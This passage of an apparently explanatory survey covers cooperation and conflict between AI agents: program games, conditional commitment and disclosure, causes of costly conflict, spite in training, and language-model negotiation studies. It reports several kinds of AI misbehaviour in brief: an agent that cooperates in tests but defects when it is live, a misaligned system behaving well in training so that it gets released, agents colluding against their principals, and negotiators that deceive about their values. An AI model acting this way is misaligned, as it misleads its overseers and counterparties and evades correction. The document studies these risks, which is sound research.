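When two copies of the program meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. The chain ends only when a copy cooperates without running a simulation, which each copy does with probability ε. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average and has about a 0.6 percent chance of exceeding 100. The last copy cooperates, so the one that simulated it does too, and so on back to the start. Both real programs therefore cooperate every time.

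A program that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking and 1 otherwise. Its average is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is 1.2 if ε is 0.05, compared with 3 for cooperating. A program that defects at random one time in ten, both in simulations and in the real game, also does worse than cooperating, averaging about 2.91. With these payoffs, occasional defection beats always cooperating only if ε is above 1/3.

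Cooper and colleagues see practical advantages in this approach because two programs that behave the same way get the same treatment, and one agent can simulate another without understanding how it works. However, the other program must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game, because otherwise it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

Another problem with the method is that three programs may keep simulating each other forever. If every program simulates both of the others 95 percent of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process has only about a 5 percent chance of ever ending. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines when they all stop. They prove that such programs can sustain any outcome in which every player does better than the worst the others could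 force on it.

Without shared random numbers, agents can't reach some of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates can each take 10 of 30 gold pieces, but a pirate who runs off with more than his share gets 14 unless the other two both hire a lawyer at the same time. If his program defects three times in four, the others can't coordinate reliably enough to stop him, and he gets more than 10 on average whatever they do. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that relies only on simulation can solve this problem.

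### Which agreements programs can sustain

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010) proved a "commitment folk theorem" for players who can make their commitments depend on one another's. Such players can sustain, in equilibrium, any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself if the others did their worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, so any achievable pair of payoffs of at least 1 each can arise in equilibrium.

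Mutual cooperation is one such outcome, but many others are much less appealing. Suppose A's program tosses a coin that both programs can see. On heads both cooperate, and on tails A defects while B cooperates. A gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. If A's program defects whenever B refuses these terms, B does best by accepting, since it would otherwise get 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching.

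The theorem therefore shows which agreements the players could keep, but not which one they will reach. If A submits a program that accepts only 4 and 1.5 while B submits one that accepts only 3 each, both programs may defect. The players face the same problem as in the demand game, except that they submit programs instead of demands. A later section describes programs that renegotiate when their terms conflict.

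Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of programs playing a prisoner's dilemma to see which equilibria it might reach. The population started with eight different programs, and those that earned more became more common. Every run ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With ten different programs, 97.5 percent of runs did. Like the earlier argument that agents learn what to expect from one another, this is weak evidence about two powerful agents that meet only once.

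### Why parties with secrets might reveal them

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs. But an agent that others can inspect might also be able to prove facts about itself that it could otherwise only claim. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that being able to prove such facts can be enough to lead people to disclose them all.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth 90, 60 or 30. Only the seller knows its value, but a free inspection report would prove it. If no seller showed a report, buyers would pay the average, 60. A seller with a car worth 90 would therefore show the report. Buyers would then pay only 45 for a car without one, so a seller with a car worth 60 would show the report too. After that, buyers would know that any car without a report was worth 30. Economists call this unravelling.

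Unravelling can fail if proof is expensive or some sellers can't provide it, because buyers then can't tell whether a seller who offers no proof is hiding something. It can also fail if the informed party gains nothing by revealing what it knows. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, a tough B could prevent a war by proving it was tough, but A would then demand 55, leaving B with the same 45 it expected from fighting.

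*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which the other side would use what it learned to give the informed party only the least that party would accept. In some equilibria, the informed party is worse off than if it could not prove anything.

Proving one fact may also reveal another that the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which B could let inspectors from A see that its army is strong, but they would also learn which of two places is B's weak point. A would launch a surprise attack if it knew the place, but it would not guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if A thinks B is probably weak, A makes a demand that a strong B will fight rather than accept.

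### Revealing a secret only to a party that is already bound

B could safely admit the inspectors if A had first committed not to exploit what they found. Clifton had suggested this order, as described earlier. DiGiovanni and Clifton work out what it can achieve when each party can make both its commitment and its disclosure depend on the other party's commitments.

In the model, each party learns its own secret, and then all parties submit commitments at the same time. Each commitment specifies when to reveal the secret and what to do afterwards. If everyone submits the expected commitments, they all reveal their secrets and carry out the deal. If one party submits something else, the others punish it without revealing their secrets, because the punishment may not work on a party that knows those secrets.

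DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can sustain any achievable outcome, as long as each party, knowing only its own secret, likes that outcome at least as much as being punished. These outcomes include efficient ones that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out for parties that can lie.

The piano's owner values it at 0.4 and the buyer values it at 0.6, but they failed to trade in the game where each wrote down a price. Suppose instead that each submits a program that reveals their true value and trades at the midpoint of the two values whenever the buyer's is higher, provided the other's program does the same. They then trade at 0.5. The buyer would like to claim a lower value, but he has to prove whatever he reports, and the seller's program won't trade if he reveals nothing.

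The same method works for the dispute in which B had either an 80 or a 20 percent chance of winning and each side lost 5 by fighting. If B has to prove its strength, a weak B can no longer pretend to be strong, and the parties can agree that a strong B gets 80 and a weak B gets 20. Whether B is strong or weak, each side gets 5 more than it would expect from war. A's average rises from 45 to 50.

The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

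- Each party can prove its secret and can't fake the proof.
- Each party can bind itself to a commitment that depends on the others' commitments, and the others can check it.
- The parties start from the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is, and they can all see a shared random signal.
- They expect one another to aim for the same deal.

The last of these comes from assuming equilibrium, and it leaves open how the parties choose a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents may still fail to reach a deal if several efficient ones could count as fair. The next section discusses a list, based on theorems like theirs, of the causes of conflict that might remain between highly capable AI systems.

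The commitments in the theorem also have to match exactly, much like Tennenholtz's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a version of Oesterheld's program that checks what the other programs do. It cooperates without checking with probability ε, so a deviating party can gain a little. They limit this gain to about 11 percent of the game's largest payoff if ε is 0.05, and about 2 percent if ε is 0.01.

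### Neural networks are not readable programs

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what a system will do in a negotiation. Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about a large network's output. FairBot would defect against a network if it couldn't prove that the network would cooperate, even if the network was sure to do so.

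Simulation avoids this problem, but it requires a working copy of the other agent, which a company or government may not want to hand over. The recipient would also need evidence that the copy matches the system that will actually act. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that sharing an agent's code may give away secrets the agent was supposed to reveal only under certain conditions. They suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that lets out only what their commitments allow.

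Partial inspection might be enough for some purposes. Duclaux and colleagues extended program games to cases where each program gets only limited information about the other. In their experiments, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information. But they also proved that transparency doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes of the original game if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees. This result leaves aside players who choose programs at random.

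Suppose A runs black-box tests on B's agent in 1,000 negotiations, and it cooperates in all of them. This reassures A only if the agent can't distinguish the real negotiation from the tests. Otherwise, B could have built an agent that cooperates in tests and defects in the real negotiation, and A would have seen the same results.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied a model closer to neural networks, in which each player chooses numbers instead of writing code. In the simplest version, each player has one number, which it adjusts step by step to increase its own payoff. Raising the number makes that player more likely to cooperate. It also makes the other player more likely to cooperate, by an amount that depends on the "coupling" between them.

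Suppose both players start out cooperating half the time. With the payoffs used here, a small increase in A's probability of cooperating lowers A's expected payoff by 1.5 times the increase, while the same increase in B's probability raises it by 3.5 times the increase. A therefore moves towards cooperation if B's response is more than 1.5/3.5, or 3/7, as large as A's own change. If B's response is smaller than that, both players move towards defection.

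This threshold is the amount of responsiveness cooperation needs, but in the simple version the researchers built that responsiveness in. When they had small neural networks learn it instead, networks that started above the threshold reached high payoffs, while those that started with no coupling did not do so reliably. Since each player in the model has full access to the other's numbers, even complete transparency may not lead to cooperation if nothing in training encourages the agents to use it.

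### Language models as authors and judges of programs

Before language models, programs that tried to analyse one another did poorly in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Newer models may well do better.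 But the question was fairly easy because the opponent was harmless, and how a program treats such an opponent is little evidence of how it treats one that might punish it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten stages of play, each lasting ten rounds. Before writing a new program, the model could study its opponent's previous one. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two kinds.

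The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first stage. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had behaved, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and were often variants of tit-for-tat. Since repeated play can sustain cooperation without code-reading, the experiment gives little evidence about a single encounter, where Tennenholtz's program makes cooperation possible.

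The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, plain payoff maximisers displaced both kinds.

In Glass's experiment, each player's strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. One player has 60 and can either split it evenly or take it all, and the other has no say. A language model reads both documents and decides what the first player's strategy implies, and the players then swap roles. Of nine strategies, "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4.

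If everyone always takes, nobody gains by switching, so this is still an equilibrium. Glass argues that authors who are unsure what others will submit have no reason to choose always taking, because another of the nine strategies never does worse and sometimes does better. That argument holds only for these nine strategies, because for any strategy, someone could write another that recognises it and penalises it.

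When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. The language model chose sharing, filling part of the role that Löb's theorem played for FairBot. Two other models judged the same matches and agreed with at least 96 percent of the decisions, so the results don't depend on one model's quirks. But all three models applied the strategies faithfully, so neither player faced the risk that the other would depart from its document.

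Even with full transparency and a reliable judge, two of the top three strategies took everything from each other. One punishes any agent that shares with exploiters, including agents that share with everybody. The other protects agents that share with everybody by punishing those that take from them. Each strategy shares with copies of itself but treats the other as a wrongdoer.

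## Would highly capable AI systems avoid costly conflict?

Two of the strategies in Glass's experiment took everything from each other, although a reliable judge could read both. An optimist might reply that more capable agents would not make this mistake. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in their 2022 essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, call this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", a name they credit to the researcher Allan Dafoe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work. The hypothesis is that sufficiently advanced systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another.

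### The case for optimism

War wastes resources, so two AI systems that agree on its likely result should divide the prize accordingly instead of fighting. In Fearon's example, that could mean a split of 60 to 40. States often miss such deals because they hide their strength or can't commit to keeping an agreement. Clifton sees some reason to expect AI systems to do better, because each could let the other examine copies of it to learn what commitments it has made.

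The two systems could also jointly build a successor, a new AI system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". If they give the successor all their resources, neither has to rely on the other's promises, because each can check the new system's design and neither keeps the means to attack. With this arrangement, B in the two-year example could not have gone back on its promise to give A 60 in the second year.

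A and B would need to choose the successor's goal carefully. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and they have enough metal for 100 of either. If the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two goals, counting a paperclip as 0.6 and a staple as 0.4, it will turn all the metal into paperclips, so B would refuse to build it. The treaty would have to fix the split at 60 to 40, or tell the successor to draw lots between the two goals.

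Handing over control is also risky, because if A gives up its weapons first, B can keep its own and attack. A and B could transfer control gradually, but this works only if no single step changes the odds of winning by much.

Dividing a prize by expected strength also gives each side a reason to arm before the talks. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and either side can spend 4 on weapons to raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Its share then rises by 10, so it gains 6 by arming, whatever the other does. If both arm, the odds don't change and each has lost 4. To avoid this, they would have to reach a binding deal before either started arming.

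Similarity between AI agents may help them cooperate where treaties don't. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents may often deal with near-copies of themselves. Some decision theorists think an agent in this position should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, such an agent cooperates if it thinks the other will match its choice more than 5/7 (about 71 percent) of the time.

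### Six causes of costly conflict

Clifton's essay in the series lists the ways rational agents could still end up with an outcome they all like less than another available one.

| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a party can't or won't reveal | The piano's owner and the buyer hide what it is worth to them | Proof that a party can give safely |
| Inability to commit | The prisoner's dilemma | Commitments that depend on the other party's |
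| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots | Two countries claim the same holy site | A binding lottery |
| Settling on an inefficient equilibrium | Two hunters chase hares when they could have caught a stag together | Confidence that the other will cooperate |
| Miscoordination | Both parties demand 60 out of 100 | No known device does so reliably |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperators | An agent defects because it expects worse if it tries to cooperate | Knowing that the other won't punish it |

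Clifton thinks private information, the inability to commit and miscoordination matter most. Fearon left out miscoordination because, as Clifton reads him, he assumed that parties settle on an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists.

In a game called the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag worth 4 to each of them if both hunt it, while either can catch a hare worth 3 alone. If each expects the other to hunt hares, each does best by hunting hares too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses this game to show that understanding the payoffs is not enough for cooperation. Clifton considers this an unlikely cause of conflict, since the agents would have to predict each other correctly and still settle on an outcome they both like less.

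Fear of punishment can prevent cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma where each player can also punish the other, leaving it with −10. Suppose A can submit either FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will, or a program that always defects. A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B has submitted a program that punishes FairBot but only defects against a defector, and an 80 percent chance that B has submitted FairBot. A's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 from FairBot and 1 from always defecting. So A defects, and if B reasons the same way, both get 1 instead of 3. Clifton calls this situation implausible but can't rule it out, because a rational agent can still hold strange beliefs about others.

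### Is the list complete?

Clifton argues that the full list is complete, and that the three main causes alone cover everything except a few implausible cases. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, present a shorter version as the first exhaustive one. The argument, which Clifton describes as informal, runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agents are in equilibrium, so that each knows the others' strategies and responds as well as it can. If an efficient equilibrium was available, they settled on an inefficient one.
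2. If no efficient equilibrium was available and nobody had secrets, the agents must have lacked something that the commitment folk theorem requires. Either they couldn't make commitments that depended on one another, or they needed to draw lots and couldn't.
3. If somebody did have a secret that mattered, that party couldn't or wouldn't reveal it. Otherwise, the previous step would apply.
4. Now suppose the agents are not in equilibrium. If each played its part in some efficient equilibrium, but not the same one, they miscoordinated. If one of them chose a strategy that fits no efficient equilibrium, even though it could have offered to cooperate conditionally, it must have feared punishment for cooperating.

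The first three steps look sound, partly because the categories are so broad. "Inability to commit" covers the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's growing strength and the advantage of striking first. As with the Coase theorem, broad definitions make the claim harder to refute but less informative, and we cannot infer from the list how often any of the causes would operate. The list is mainly useful for matching causes to remedies. Conditional commitments address one cause and conditional disclosure another, but DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that neither prevents miscoordination.

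The last step has a small gap. If A is wrongly certain that B will defect whatever A does, A expects a payoff of 1 from either FairBot or always defecting, so it may choose to defect without fearing any punishment.

In the appendix, Clifton also counts indivisible prizes as a cause of costly conflict, but claims in a footnote that rational agents who fight over one have not behaved inefficiently. The appendix fits the essay's definition better. If A wins the holy site in a fight, both sides would have been better off had B handed it over without one, even if neither could have known this beforehand.

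A more serious limit is that the list covers only agents that maximise expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the common argument that advanced AI will behave this way because others could exploit it if it didn't. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It will pay a trader a little to swap its banana for an apple, then the apple for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, leaving it with the fruit it started with and less money. This is a reason to avoid such preferences, but an AI system that never meets such a trader loses nothing by having them.

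The list also treats each party as a single agent. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders benefit while others suffer the losses. Something similar could happen if one part of an AI system, or of the company running it, decides whether to fight and another part suffers the losses.

### Why capability may not be enough

If AI systems could make any commitment and prove any fact, secrets and distrust would no longer rule out an efficient deal. Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable systems might not be able to do both.

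The first is competitive pressure. Suppose two AI systems can't read each other, and making one readable takes months of redesign. If A does this while B spends that time getting stronger, A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the winner gets 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, A's expected gain from war falls from 40 to 10, so B can offer it much worse terms. A therefore stays unreadable, and B does the same, although both would be better off if they both became readable. They could agree to redesign themselves at the same pace, but it is hard for each to verify that the other is doing so when neither can read the other. Clifton thinks this trade-off is most likely early in the development of AGI, while several systems are competing.

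Early AI systems might also be able to start a ruinous conflict before they can design successors, examine one another's inner workings or reflect on their own reasoning well enough to foresee a clash. Until then, they may be little better than people at overcoming secrecy and distrust. This seems the most pressing of Clifton's reasons, because nobody can yet understand a neural network well enough to confirm how it would bargain. Hammond and colleagues add that if AI systems improve at cyberattacks more than at defence, coercion could become easier and more common. Even if systems soon learn to examine one another's inner workings, a demand that one of them locked in before then might do lasting damage.

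Finally, some facts may be too complex to verify. Clifton imagines two civilisations of AI systems in the far future. One could learn how willing the other was to fight only by running computationally demanding simulations of its behaviour in many hypothetical situations, and it might never be sure that the other had revealed its real motives. But the parties often don't need exact knowledge. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6, but A puts it at 0.65 and B puts it at 0.55. With costs of 10 each, A accepts anything above 55 and B will concede anything below 65, so they can still make a deal. Limits of computation therefore matter most when the costs of war are low or the parties' estimates are far apart.

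### Preferences that make conflict less costly

The agents discussed so far care only about what they get for themselves. Some agents may also want the other side to lose. Clifton calls preferences "conflict-prone" when they shrink the set of deals an agent prefers to conflict.

In Fearon's example, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize of 100 and war costs each side 10, so both prefer a split to war if it gives A between 50 and 70. If each values a loss of 1 to the other as much as a gain of 0.5 to itself, the range shrinks to about 56.7 to 63.3. If each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, only a split of exactly 60 to 40 is as good as war for both. If they are more spiteful than that, every split is worse than war for at least one of them.

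An agent can also be unforgiving, meaning it would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. When two such agents want different settlements, they act as if they had committed to incompatible demands, though neither chose to. Clifton thinks agents that lose nothing from conflict are unlikely. Milder versions of these preferences still matter because they narrow the range of acceptable deals, which leaves less room for bluffing or mistakes.

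Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hostility to a particular group. They suggest several ways in which training might produce spite:

- Other agents may give in to an agent that seems willing to suffer in order to hurt them, so training rewards it for being spiteful.
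- Training may reward agents directly for harming their rivals.
- An AI system may learn spite from people, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when it doesn't help.
- A useful habit, such as punishing cheats, may turn into a general wish to harm them.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld explains that rewarding agents for their rank can give them a reason to harm their rivals. Suppose an agent has 100 points, its rival has 103, and the agent can give up 1 point to make the rival lose 100. The agent would do this if it were trying to win rather than maximize its own points. A developer who trains several models together and keeps the highest scorer creates the same incentive. For tournaments, Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, having each play only against the other group,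 and ranking them only within their own, so that no entrant gains by harming an opponent. However, each entrant then meets about half as many opponents, which makes the scores a less reliable measure of skill.

Excessive punishment could be harder to remove. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. Since neither defects, neither carries out the punishment, so training has no chance to correct it. Developers may then deploy agents with a harsh policy that nobody has seen.

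Macé and colleagues propose rewarding agents for their own performance rather than their rank, filtering spiteful examples out of training data, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour. They say developers would need a way to tell spite from reasonable punishment, since an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit. They also note that a less spiteful agent might receive worse offers from its rivals, but they expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know how spiteful the agent is or may have already settled on their own policies.

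These arguments mostly rely on analogies with evolution and human behaviour, and do not show that ordinary AI training produces spite. Later CLR research on language model personas, described below, examines such traits more directly.

### Would aligned AI systems still fight?

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its overseers want. Making AI systems intent-aligned might seem enough to prevent costly conflict, because few people want a ruinous war.

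However, Hammond and colleagues argue that AI agents aligned with different people or organisations can still come into conflict if the interests of those people or organisations diverge. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* adds that such agents may act too fast for people to settle disputes by existing means, and calls for democratic procedures that everyone affected would respect.

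Even a small difference in goals can leave both sides much worse off. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, each receives that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. If both name 100, each gets 100, but a player who switches to 99 gets 101. The other then does better by naming 98, and the same reasoning continues down to 2, which both players name in the only equilibrium. Their goals are almost identical, since each player's payoff is always within 2 of the lower number, but without a binding agreement this reasoning leaves each of them with 2 instead of 100.

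In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Clifton and colleagues set aside wars that an AI system's overseers would endorse, since better AI design would not solve those. They ask how aligned systems could start a conflict that none of their overseers would endorse after careful thought. A system would have to lack an ability it needed to avoid the conflict, or misunderstand what its overseers wanted, and consulting them would also have to fail. Consultation could fail if the system had already locked in a design that can't make or verify commitments, if a catastrophe had left its overseers unable to correct it, or if the system had unintentionally distorted their judgement.

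Many of these failures look avoidable if the system asks before doing anything irreversible. Arguably, researchers should also concentrate on alignment and leave the study of bargaining to aligned AI assistants, which could do it much faster. Clifton and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend postponing questions that such assistants could answer, and they grant that alignment research may be the better way to reduce conflict. But an assistant could make a disastrous commitment before anyone asked it to study commitments. They therefore suggest writing a manual for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about bargaining to encourage, and which to discourage in early systems.

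Clifton and colleagues also argue that alignment may not be necessary for reducing conflict. If developers stop rewarding models for outscoring one another, they remove a pressure towards spite, whatever other goals the models learn. They compare this to human evolution, where an observer could not have predicted exactly what people would value, but might have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another. A misaligned system without spite could still be a disaster for people, but it might be less likely to cause something worse than extinction.

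This plan works only if early training has lasting effects. A misaligned system may eventually understand that it is in training and behave well just so that its developers will release it. From then on, rewards may no longer change what it wants. According to Macé and colleagues, developers would have to predict which motives form before that point and which of them remain in the system's final goals. They are not confident that this is possible, but they think some of the measures take little enough effort to be worth pursuing.

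### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. They use "miscoordination" only when agents share a goal and fail to achieve it, and "conflict" when agents with partly different goals reach an inefficient outcome. If two agents each demand 60 out of 100, Clifton would call the failure miscoordination, while Hammond and colleagues would call it conflict.

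In one experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one language model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule that they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose clashing rules on purpose, and the models are now old, so the experiment shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

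Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict, because the agents' goals lead them away from the outcome people want, and greater capability may make them better at pursuing those goals. AI systems might solve today's human disputes but have more complicated ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

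Their report also covers failures that can occur without rational agents. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Clifton's list doesn't cover this kind of failure because neither program was maximising expected utility.

The list also leaves out collusion, in which agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins then rose by 9 percent in markets with competitors, and by 28 percent in markets with only two stations. AI systems that could inspect one another and make binding agreements would find it easier to avoid war, but also easier to collude against the people they work for. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but their series doesn't cover it.

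## Language-model agents that buy, sell and negotiate

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to bargain in plain English. Two players had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player's values for the items added up to 10 points, and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

One network learned only by imitating about 5,800 negotiations between people. A second started the same way and then trained against the first using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns points. A third also simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing each message. The average scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

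| Network | Reached a deal with people | Its score when they agreed | Its average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and simulation | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The hardest bargainer won much better terms in the deals it closed, but it lost so many deals that it did no better overall than the imitator, and the people it faced did worse. It lost deals partly because it had practiced against the imitator, which usually gave in, so it learned to repeat the same demand in slightly different words. People often walked away instead, even though this left them with nothing.

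The network also learned, without being taught, to feign interest in an item that was worthless to it so that it could "concede" the item later. This is a small example of Fearon's private information problem, because the network gained by misrepresenting its values.

### Mistakes and rational failures

A missed deal can be a mistake, or it can result from a strategy that works well on average. An agent fails through incompetence when it could have served its own goals better with the information it had. For example, it might pay more than its limit, misread the terms or take the first offer without looking at a better one. Such failures should become rarer as agents become more capable.

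In a rational failure, both parties do the best they can and still miss a deal, as the piano's owner and the buyer did. One way to tell such a failure from a mistake is to ask whether holding out helped. The agent that bargained hardest in the 2017 experiment got better terms but gained nothing overall. But its strategy suited the partner it had practised with, and its error was to use the same strategy with people. This resembles the demand game, in which an agent responds sensibly to a wrong belief about what the other will accept.

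### How often language models miss a possible sale

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the piano example. They gave a buyer and a seller secret price limits for products from Craigslist and Amazon. The seller posted a price, and the two then exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Formal offers were separate from the messages, so it was clear what the agents had agreed.

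Five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in 15,000 negotiations. In 10,000 of these, the buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's, so a deal was possible. The agents reached a deal in about 94 percent of those 10,000, and sellers took about 63 percent of the gains.

| Model | Deals made as buyer | Share of gains as buyer | Deals made as seller | Share of gains as seller |
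|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 35.1% | 92.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 57.6% |

As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its price most slowly and missed the most deals. It still captured 66.6 percent of the available gains (its share of the gains multiplied by the proportion of deals it made), while GPT-4.1 made more deals but captured only 54.9 percent. Like the piano's owner, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from a strategy that missed some mutually beneficial trades.

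As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its offers quickly and ended its negotiations soonest. It made the fewest deals of any buyer and got the smallest share of the gains.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro could probably have avoided some of its losses. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit and then lowered its price quickly, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It won the largest share and made the most deals. A very high opening price may not lose sales if the seller is willing to lower it.

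### Comparing the results with the theoretical limit

A 94 percent deal rate can be consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the theorem's limit on trade depends on the range of values the parties might have. In the standard example, even the best procedure misses 7 in 16 worthwhile trades, but in some other settings it captures nearly all of the possible gains. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of them.

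Many of the sales in this experiment were of the easier kind. For a Craigslist item listed at $200, the researchers drew the seller's limit from the range $60 to $90 and the buyer's from $40 to $210. If the price were fixed at $90, every seller would accept it, and so would every buyer whose limit was at least $90. This would produce 89 percent of the worthwhile deals and 98 percent of the possible gains, because the missed deals would be worth only $10 on average, compared with $75 for the completed ones.

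So the theorem explains few of the larger missed deals for items like this one. Bergemann and colleagues mention the theorem as background when they note that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. But the agents could only look up past prices and did not have the exact ranges, so they could not have determined that $90 would suit every seller.

The 94 percent is also a share of the possible deals, not of the money to be gained from them. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 80 percent of the possible deals when its limit was in the second-lowest fifth of buyers' limits, and 90 percent when it was in the highest fifth. Buyers with low limits have less to gain, so the missed deals were probably worth less than average. In that respect they resemble the trades that a rational buyer and seller would miss. o3 showed almost no such pattern. As a buyer, it made between 97 and 99 percent of the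 possible deals whatever its limit.

### Broken limits and first offers

In the other 5,000 negotiations, no price could suit both sides, so the agents should have walked away. GPT-4.1 nonetheless sold below its limit in 11.5 percent of these cases when o3 was the buyer, while o3 never did so as the seller. These sales were clear failures of competence, though they were bad deals rather than missed ones. Such errors might be more common in ordinary use, because the researchers had given the agents expert advice on tactics and told them to check every price against their limit.

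Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, let agents bargain in ordinary conversation over electronics, vehicles and real estate. They paired nine models in every combination and ran each pairing on 50 products with five buyer budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

Some buyers went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Other pairs repeated themselves without reaching a deal. However, the overall deal rates do not show how many worthwhile deals the agents missed. One budget was only 80 percent of the wholesale cost, so the right outcome was no deal. Another equalled the wholesale cost, so the seller had nothing to gain.

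Buyers with large budgets also settled more readily and got smaller discounts. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure because they had told the buyers to get the lowest possible price. Settling more readily is a mistake if the budget is only a spending cap, because a higher cap does not make the product worth more. But if the budget reflects how much the customer values the product, it may be sensible, because a customer who values the product more has more to lose if the sale falls through.

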